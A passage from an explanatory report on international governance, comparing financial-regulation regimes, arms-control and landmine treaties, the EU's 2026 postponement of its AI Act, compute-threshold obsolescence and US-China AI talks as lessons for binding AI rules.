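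Economists disagree about how much gray-listing reduces a country's capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used newer data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and found a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the earlier estimate.

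The effect of listing is hard to isolate because the FATF lists countries for their weak institutions, which also deter investors. Banks may also react before the announcement, since the review takes so long. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also compared flows immediately before and after the FATF published its decisions. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP, which suggests that the listing itself has an effect. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

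Other researchers have found no correlation between listing and any of four measures of financial flows. They point out that banks already consult many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they learn little from the FATF's list. They think governments reform because they believe a listing will hurt them, whether or not it does.

There is better evidence that the list changes laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that the list significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. That does not show that the flow of dirty money around the world has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not measure this, and they cite work arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Passing a law may be easier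 than reducing the flow of dirty money, which is the problem Downs and colleagues identified with counting compliance.

The effect of pressure through banks also depends on the target. Inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing countries and in economies more open to trade. Some governments still move slowly under this pressure. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF had put Vietnam on notice for its slow reforms. Iran and North Korea, which already have little access to foreign banks, remain on the stricter blacklist.

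The FATF, whose decisions require consensus, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not managed to list it. To treat Russia as high-risk, the EU had to create a separate category, which took effect in January 2026, as FIAU's *EU Commission Delegated Acts on High-Risk Third Countries* explains.

### How Basel standards become national law

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors founded in 1974, also makes decisions without legal force. In its 1988 accord, the committee agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Ordinary business loans counted in full and loans to rich governments counted as zero, so a bank with £100 million of business loans needed £8 million of capital.

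The accord came about in good part because of a threat from American and British authorities. In January 1987 they agreed on a common capital standard, which they could have applied to foreign banks operating in New York and London. Japanese banks had relatively little capital and were expanding in both cities. Within months Japan accepted the principle of a common standard, and the other members followed. Governments then wrote the standard into their own laws and banking regulations, which made it binding on banks.

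If a country ignores Basel standards, foreign supervisors may refuse to license its banks, the International Monetary Fund and World Bank may criticise its supervision, and lenders may charge its banks more. The Basel Committee also grades its members' rules, but this has much less effect on a large economy. In 2014 the Committee rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, but the EU kept most of the exemptions that had led to the rating.

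Average capital ratios among major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to a working group of the Committee itself. The group could not tell how much of the increase came from the accord and how much from market pressure. The standards also did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. As with the whaling quotas, the danger could grow even while the limits were obeyed. Many banks that failed or needed rescue had met the required ratios, but the rules had badly underestimated the risk of some mortgage investments.

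### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Four conditions recur in these cases. The table lists "an affordable way to comply" instead of "cheap substitutes" so that the condition also covers bank supervision, which doesn't involve replacing a chemical.

| | Ozone | Climate | Money laundering | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed harm** | Cancer and damage to crops | Wide agreement on causes, dispute over who pays | Crime and terrorism | Bank failures that spread abroad |
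| **Few producers** | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone emits | Many banks, but a few financial centres | Large banks in a few financial centres |
| **An affordable way to comply** | Substitutes, once the treaty created demand | Expensive in the 1990s, often cheap now | New laws and supervisors | More capital, raised over several years |
| **A price for staying outside** | Loss of trade in CFCs | Very little | Loss of foreign money, real or feared | Worse access to New York and London |
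| **Outcome** | Binding phase-out | Binding procedures, self-chosen targets | Laws nearly everywhere, uneven practice | National rules, with exemptions |

Four well-known cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially as ozone had all of them at once. They are still a useful checklist.

**Agreed harm** is hard to establish for AI. Pouget and colleagues expect AI's effects to be harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. Atmospheric scientists could fly their own instruments through the ozone hole, but AI researchers need a company's permission to study an unreleased model. AI's harms are also harder to separate from its benefits. Nobody wanted the chlorine that CFCs released, but governments want AI that can find software flaws, an ability that also helps attackers. Agreement is more likely on narrow harms, such as AI-generated images of child abuse.

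On **the number of producers**, AI compares well even with ozone, because a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights, while CFCs had to be made in a factory. The United States also campaigned for the ozone treaty when it was a leading producer of CFCs. It is now the leading producer of frontier AI and opposes even a UN panel that only gives advice.

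A more capable model has no substitute the way a refrigerant did, because capability is what customers pay for. The nearest equivalent would be methods that make powerful models safe at little extra cost, such as reliable ways of controlling them and cheap independent tests. DuPont's shelved replacement suggests that companies might develop such methods faster if a rule created demand for them. But DuPont already knew what its replacement was, while AI developers still lack reliable methods of control.

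**A penalty for staying outside** is the condition governments could most easily create. They could make access to advanced chips, cloud computing or large consumer markets depend on accepting common rules. An AI body could also review countries as the FATF does and publish the results, but it would need buyers, insurers and lenders to act on them. Such pressure would probably work on countries that depend on foreign AI. It would work much less well on the United States or China, just as the FATF could not list Russia and the Basel Committee could not make the EU give up its exemptions. The Anglo-American bank deal of 1987 is a more promising precedent, because the governments that controlled the most important markets bound themselves first and others followed. However, those two governments were close allies, which the United States and China are not.

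## How do binding rules erode?

A trade penalty can bring a state into a treaty, but it cannot guarantee that the treaty's rules will stay effective. States may withdraw from a treaty, let it expire or break it. They may postpone or narrow a rule while leaving it in force, or keep an institution running after it has stopped achieving anything. Technology can also change until a rule no longer covers what its drafters intended.

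In AI, binding rules have eroded most clearly through delay and narrowing. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of its AI Act six days before the rules were due to apply. The Act is a regional law, but it is also how the EU carries out the only AI treaty.

### Withdrawal, expiry and breach

The Ottawa convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the treaty had 166 parties before five European states gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A state can leave six months after giving notice, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 December, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, as Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reported, and Poland on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

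The drafters tried to stop states from leaving when they would most want to use mines, so a state at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. The clause did not stop the five from leaving because they were at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty, although the text has no provision for that. Abramson reports that the other parties rejected the suspension and called on Ukraine to engage with them. They expressed "regret" over the five departures, a response that New Zealand and four Latin American countries thought too weak.

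The convention has kept about 97% of its members. But the five that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus, so they are among the members most likely to need to defend a land border. An AI treaty could similarly keep nearly all its members but lose most of its effect if the United States or China left.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) points out that its expiry left the two countries with no agreed limits on such weapons for the first time in over 50 years. An end date can make a treaty easier to sign, but the treaty then needs a new agreement to survive, and the parties may have to negotiate it when relations are at their worst.

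New START had lost much of its value before it expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its sites. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides keep to the numerical limits anyway, but his offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. The United States had not responded by the time Messmer published her paper in May 2026.

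The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 failed after an alleged breach. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations involving its missile-defence launchers. The two sides could discuss disputes in a commission set up under the treaty, but no one had the authority to rule on them.

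The United States announced in October 2018 that it intended to leave the INF Treaty, suspended its obligations in February 2019 (not 2018, as Messmer writes) and left that August. If its accusation that Russia was violating the treaty was correct, the United States had by then complied for at least five years while Russia did not. Few governments would put up with that for long, so an unresolved breach tends to end in withdrawal.

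### How often do states leave?

*Hello, goodbye* (2019), by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examines withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. It found about 200, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other states had already left, an effect the paper calls contagion. Rising nationalism, the popular explanation, did not account for the withdrawals.

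These are correlations, and it is hard to tell whether one state's exit prompts others or whether the exits share a cause. Five states left the Ottawa landmine convention within two months of each other, but all five border Russia and may have been responding to the same threat. The study covers organisations, not treaties that lack an organisation, so it is only a rough guide to how often states leave treaties like the Ottawa convention.

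American policy has since made three withdrawals a year look low. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN system. The list included the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States separately left the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement later that month, and its exit from UNESCO is due to take effect at the end of December 2026.

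One order therefore announced 66 exits, about a third as many as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted for all states over some seventy years. The comparison exaggerates the change, because many of the 66 are UN offices or loose coalitions that the two researchers would not have counted as separate organisations, and "withdrawing" from a UN office mostly means no longer paying for it or attending its meetings. But the 66 also include the climate convention, a treaty that the Senate approved in 1992 and that a president has decided to leave without asking the Senate again.

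The United States could abandon the Council of Europe's AI convention even more easily. It has signed the convention but not ratified it, so it would only have to announce that it no longer intends to join, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

### Organisations that outlive their purpose

An institution can also become ineffective without losing any members. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), by the political scientist Julia Gray, classified about 52% of international economic organisations as alive and nearly 10% as dead. The remaining 38% were zombies, meaning they still operated fairly regularly but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations were more likely to stay alive if members gave the staff some independence and if they could attract able people, which depended partly on how desirable their host city was to live in.

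The Arab Maghreb Union is one such organisation. Five North African states founded it in 1989 to build a common market. It still has a secretariat in Rabat, but its heads of state have not held a summit since 1994.

Gray's figures come from economic organisations, so the share of AI bodies that end up the same way may not be 38%. The figures still suggest that the number of institutions would be a poor measure of AI governance in 2040. The AI convention's Conference of the Parties could keep collecting governments' reports for decades without changing any government's behaviour. Late or copied reports would probably be the first sign of this.

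### What the EU did to its AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. The largest set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and healthcare, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products were due to apply a year later.

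In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to change these dates. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that governments and members of the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council of the EU, where governments vote, followed on 29 June. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

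| Rule | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A supervised test environment ("sandbox") in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
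| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

A delay of this kind can have permanent effects. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it may keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change. The 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems therefore gives companies 16 more months to qualify products for this exemption.

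The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, a duty that is much easier to comply with. The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The definition of a "safety component", one of the tests for whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, now excludes AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or helping the user.

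Other changes strengthened the law. A new ban on sexual deepfakes followed a scandal over images made with xAI's Grok. The EU's AI Office became solely responsible for supervising many systems built on general-purpose models from the same corporate group. Legislators also rejected a Commission proposal, described in CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, to drop the public registration of systems that companies themselves declare to be low-risk. The final law keeps the registration but shortens the form.

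The Omnibus also left in place the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was using these rules to question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Questioning is the mildest step available, and an open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter also complains that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

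### Practical necessity or retreat?

The missing technical standards give supporters of the delay a strong argument. The Act says that a high-risk system should be accurate and robust, for instance, but leaves it to standards to specify how a company can show this. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one that August. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

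Without standards, each company would have had to work out the requirements alone and hope that regulators agreed. The European Parliament and Council concluded that this made compliance more expensive than expected and that they could not justify keeping the old date. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too, but did not get that.

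Critics saw a retreat under pressure. EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard won protections for digital human rights* (2025), a letter from 133 organisations, warned that the wider package of digital reforms would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Amnesty International and eight other groups urged legislators to reject the final deal, arguing that it would encourage lobbyists and make it normal to reopen settled protections.

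Some of the pressure to weaken the AI Act came from the United States. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) cites a *Financial Times* report in which an unnamed EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. Asked about this, a Commission spokesman said that the EU listens to concerns but that the decision does not belong to a third country, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). The US commerce secretary tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further changes in digital rules, but CEPA notes that his demands concerned two other laws, on digital markets and online platforms, which the Omnibus did not change.

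The order of events favours the supporters on the main point, because the first standards deadline passed and European companies asked for a pause months before the American talks were reported. Missing standards explain the new dates but not the weaker duty on staff training, which the EU justified by the burden on smaller firms. The delay looks like mainly an administrative failure, while some of the narrowing looks like a political choice that the failure made easier to pass.

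The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, believes the Act regulates too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. If she is right, the argument for delay may return. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards, on companies' quality management, and were still developing the others. If most are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument again, and the EU will have a precedent for granting another postponement.

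### Why a European law matters elsewhere

Negotiators agreed on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. Eight days later, the EU ratified the AI convention. Under the Council decision published on EUR-Lex, it will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU accepted an international duty to address the risks of AI in the same month that it agreed to postpone its main domestic means of doing so.

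This did not breach the convention, which was not yet in force and contains no timetable or list of high-risk uses. Even once it is in force, a party will be able to do the same, because the convention's duties are general enough to allow weaker national rules, and tracking the treaty alone would not reveal this erosion.

European law also spreads without treaties. Companies that want to sell in a large market often apply its rules everywhere, and other governments borrow the text, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. CEPA sees a "Washington Pull" drawing Europe towards looser American rules instead. A country that had planned to copy the high-risk chapter now has no European experience to learn from until at least December 2027. Uuk reports, however, that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN after the Republican losses in the November midterm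 elections.

### When technology outgrows a rule

Export controls on computers are a well-documented case of technical obsolescence. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By 1999 a desktop Apple computer exceeded that limit. Officials could change the limit by regulation, and they raised it repeatedly, to 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. If the limit had been in the main text of a treaty, every party might have had to ratify each increase.

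A limit on the computing power used to train AI could become outdated in a more dangerous way. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if AI speeds up its own development, rules could be obsolete within months of taking effect. Even without that, developers keep needing less computing to get the same performance. If the amount needed falls by a factor *g* every year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years.

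Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The Centre for Future Generations uses a 2024 estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the rate at about sixfold. After four years at the lower rate, a developer could match the original 10²⁵ model with about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, 81 times fewer. At the higher rate, it would need nearly 1,300 times fewer. Unlicensed developers could then train models that the treaty was meant to catch, even if the treaty remained in force and every party obeyed it.

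These rates may not last, and small developers might not benefit fully because some improvements work only in very large training runs. The same limit would also become too strict for some models, because cheaper chips would let more companies afford runs above 10²⁵, even for models that are unremarkable by then. Inspectors would spend their time on those models while more worrying ones stayed below the limit.

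### Amending a treaty without ratifying it again

Treaty-makers have dealt with this problem before by putting technical details in an annex that is easier to change than the treaty itself. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, learned to do this after its earlier amendment procedure failed. Amendments to its 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties. None of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force, largely because governments did not get round to accepting them.

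The replacement convention of 1974 introduced tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent. Most technical amendments now take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Amendments normally take at least 18 months to enter into force, and a government that objects in time is not bound. After the attacks of September 2001, the IMO adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it was in force by July 2004.

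Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the limits on chemicals already listed, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notification, including any that voted against it. In 1992 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each state must decide whether to ratify. In 2016, for example, the parties agreed to control hydrofluorocarbons, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

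The delay makes a compute limit less effective, because the computing needed for a given level of performance falls in the meantime. The last two columns show how far it would fall between the adoption of a new limit and the day it applied. Four years for ratification is an assumption, and the other two periods are the shortest that the shipping and ozone rules normally allow.

| Procedure | Wait | Fall at threefold yearly progress | Fall at sixfold yearly progress |
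|---|---|---|---|
| Every party ratifies | 4 years | 81-fold | About 1,300-fold |
| Tacit acceptance | 18 months | About 5-fold | About 15-fold |
| Binding adjustment | 6 months | About 1.7-fold | About 2.4-fold |

An AI treaty could combine these ideas. The main text would oblige parties to license training above "the level set in the annex". Twice a year, a technical committee would test how much computing it took to match a reference model and recommend a new level. The parties would vote, and the new level would apply six months later. Because of this delay, the committee would have to allow for expected progress. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, it would recommend a level 1.7 times lower than one based on its latest test alone.

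The voting rule would be harder to agree on than the number. If the drafters copied the shipping convention and weighted objections by computing power, the United States could block any update alone, since it has about three quarters of the capacity in the largest known clusters. If they copied the ozone rules, a majority could impose a stricter limit on the United States or China, and either might refuse to join. A quick procedure also cannot create agreement, because tacit acceptance starts only once members have adopted an amendment. In October 2025, IMO members postponed by a year a vote on charging ships for their carbon emissions, after the United States had threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions.

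Review conferences give states regular occasions to repair a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but a 1995 conference extended it indefinitely, so it did not expire as New START did. Its 2015 and 2022 reviews, however, ended without an agreed document. The landmine convention also holds regular meetings, but these did not stop some members from withdrawing in 2025.

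The AI convention has no numbers that could go out of date. But adding a precise limit later would require either an amendment or a separate protocol. Amendment is the slowest procedure in the table because every party must accept the change.

Even an annex that kept up perfectly would eventually cover training runs too small for inspectors to find easily. A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes nearly 10,000 chips running for a month, and they fill a data centre that inspectors can find. After four years of threefold annual progress, the updated limit would correspond to about 120 chips running for a month, or about seven if progress were sixfold. Thousands of companies and universities could fit that many in a single room. At some point the parties would have to stop lowering the limit and regulate something else,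 such as what a model can do or who may use it.

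## What could bring about stronger binding rules?

An annex can update a limit on AI only after states have accepted one, and no AI treaty contains such a limit. People who want stronger rules see four ways of getting them. A crisis could frighten governments into agreeing. The United States and China could reach an understanding and turn it into a treaty. States could begin with one narrow subject, such as autonomous weapons. Or national laws could become similar enough for governments to build a treaty on them.

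None of these routes has yet produced a binding international rule on AI. Governments tried two of them in November 2026 and ended up with two more years of talks on autonomous weapons and an unwritten understanding about military AI. A crisis would probably bring the most change in the shortest time, but past crises have led to national laws and voluntary standards at least as often as to treaties.

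### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. At present the United States prefers to shield its AI industry, China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights, and most other countries care more about getting the technology than about restricting it. A financial crash caused by AI, a disaster with autonomous weapons or the loss of control over a system could change those positions. Leaders would have less time to decide, and opponents would find it harder to block them.

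Wilkinson and colleagues think a disaster alone is not enough to bring about stronger binding rules. People must also see it as a shared crisis rather than an isolated failure, someone must have the accepted authority to act, and institutions must exist that can carry out the decisions. The main players' interests must then stay aligned long enough for the reforms to last. They look for these conditions in three cases.

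The financial crisis of 2007–08 met all of these conditions. Banks failed in many major economies at about the same time, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate, and economists understood how the failures spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had staff and emergency powers. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, governments turned an older body into the Financial Stability Board, and the Basel Committee wrote stricter capital rules, known as Basel III. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

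In a single day in May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and demanded payment to release them. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A lone researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the international effect was minimal. They say the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits to cyberattacks, but the UN norms they cite date from 2015, so WannaCry can only have reinforced them.

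They cite COVID-19 as an example of failure. The pandemic was large and urgent enough that it could have forced cooperation, but governments disputed its origin, treated scientists as partisans and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

The ranking changes if the test is whether states accepted new legal duties. The table adds the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which the paper mentions more briefly.

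| Crisis | Main international results | Binding on states? |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and on emergency help | Yes |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Board and Basel III | No, although national laws bind the banks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Reinforced norms on attacking hospitals and other vital services | No |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Amended International Health Regulations, and the Pandemic Agreement | The regulations yes, the Agreement not yet |

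The response to COVID-19, supposedly the failure, therefore produced more international law than the successful response to the banking crisis. The amended health regulations took effect in September 2025 for nearly every country, but not the United States, which had rejected them. Yet Basel III probably changed more behaviour without any treaty, because regulators could put pressure on banks and on each other. The greater amount of law therefore doesn't show that governments handled COVID-19 better than the banking crisis.

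Chernobyl is the best evidence that a crisis can produce a treaty quickly. The reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted two conventions in September, and the one on reporting accidents was in force by the end of October. But that convention required little of governments. They mainly had to warn others about an accident that might spread radiation across borders, and they could go on running the same reactors. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994.

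### Treaties in a drawer

The Chernobyl negotiators had guidelines to work from, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published some on reporting accidents and on mutual help in the two years before the explosion. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for AI in the same way, with "off-the-shelf" treaties that diplomats draft now and keep until a crisis makes them acceptable.

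Such a draft would need a fixed core, with states having already agreed on its scope, main duties and vocabulary. The rest should be divided into modules so that governments could adopt the ones that suited the emergency. The draft should also rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. For example, the core might require each party to report a serious AI incident within a day, while separate modules could cover suspending a model, sharing technical evidence and helping affected countries. If an automated attack hit banks, states might adopt the first two modules and leave the third for later.

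Wilkinson and colleagues also want states to agree in advance on "red lines" that mark unacceptable risks. Crossing one would trigger certain procedures. They would give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and set up direct lines between governments. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for a treaty.

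All of this requires fairly few resources, and most of it would be useful even without a crisis. But a draft that named today's most dangerous capabilities might be useless in three years, so it would have to leave the technical detail to an annex. Governments that accept a text while it requires nothing of them may also reject it once it applies to a company they want to protect.

### Crises that produce bad rules, or none

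In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht also expects AI agreements to come out of emergencies, and he worries about their quality. He imagines late-night summits where heads of government decide and specialists have little influence. He compares this to the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, whose drafters ignored expert advice because voters wanted Germany punished. Most historians would give a more complicated account of Versailles, but frightened governments could certainly write a bad AI treaty, such as one that bans the technique used in the last attack but overlooks the next one.

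A crisis might also fail to produce stronger rules. Wilkinson and colleagues point to climate change, where mounting damage has produced commitments that are too weak for the problem. They expect the best results from crises that harm all the major powers equally and have clear causes. An AI crisis might well have neither feature. It would probably start with one company's model in one country, so rivals would have somebody to blame, as they did with COVID-19. Experts might also disagree about the cause or how serious the danger was, as in the dispute over Fable 5.

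Most of the foreign-policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations thought that a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent. Even if they are right, relying on an accident means accepting the harm it causes and assuming that governments will still be able to respond.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese leaders began discussing AI safety in 2026, although no AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl had occurred. Ahead of their September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed the subject's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. This counts slightly against the view that only a crisis can bring about stronger binding rules, although governments find it much easier to talk than to accept obligations.

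The September meeting produced a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This may be only a change of label, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty, because a duty concerning superintelligence in the usual sense would apply only to systems far more capable than people, while one concerning AI in general would apply to thousands of existing products.

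A communication channel between governments helps only if both sides use it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, such channels have come before treaties. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and they signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later.

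When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their public positions on AI were far apart, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

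The public accounts of Shenzhen do not quite match:

| Account | What the leaders agreed or supported |
|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails" are needed |
| China | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives the second and third of these and notes that Trump offered no details. Bessent's version is about military decisions, while the Chinese wording could cover civilian AI as well. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of a hundred targets chosen by a machine. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) objects that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

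If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding is wider than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is not a treaty, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as a written agreement governed by international law. Spoken promises can occasionally bind a state too. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat about Greenland. Nobody has suggested that the Shenzhen understanding has that status, and a court would struggle to establish what was promised.

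### From an understanding to a treaty

Agreement between the United States and China has led to binding rules before. In June 2013 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed to work together on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Three years later the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which made the reduction a legal duty. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Kigali as an example of a treaty text that was ready years before governments would accept it, but it equally illustrates what can happen once the two largest powers agree.

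AI negotiators would lack three advantages that negotiators had in 2013: a successful treaty to amend, a draft, and industrial substitutes for many uses of the chemicals. There is no existing treaty to which the Shenzhen understanding could be added, so the two governments would have to write one. An American president can make some binding agreements without the Senate, and a short text on military AI might be possible if both leaders wanted it, though the two sides might not trust each other to keep it.

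Trade disputes could get in the way of stronger rules. Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly in Shenzhen, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to the *Straits Times* article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On the day they met, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal will test the friendlier mood.

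The United States could also bargain with its chip controls by offering China the access to computing power it wants. Leicht expects American AI diplomacy to consist of this kind of deal-making, though he thinks most of what the United States wants from other countries has nothing to do with AI regulation.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Diplomats have been trying for more than ten years to agree on rules for weapons that find, select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty limited to these weapons would not cover most AI, but it would give states agreed definitions and regular meetings, and it would settle how much control humans must keep over such weapons.

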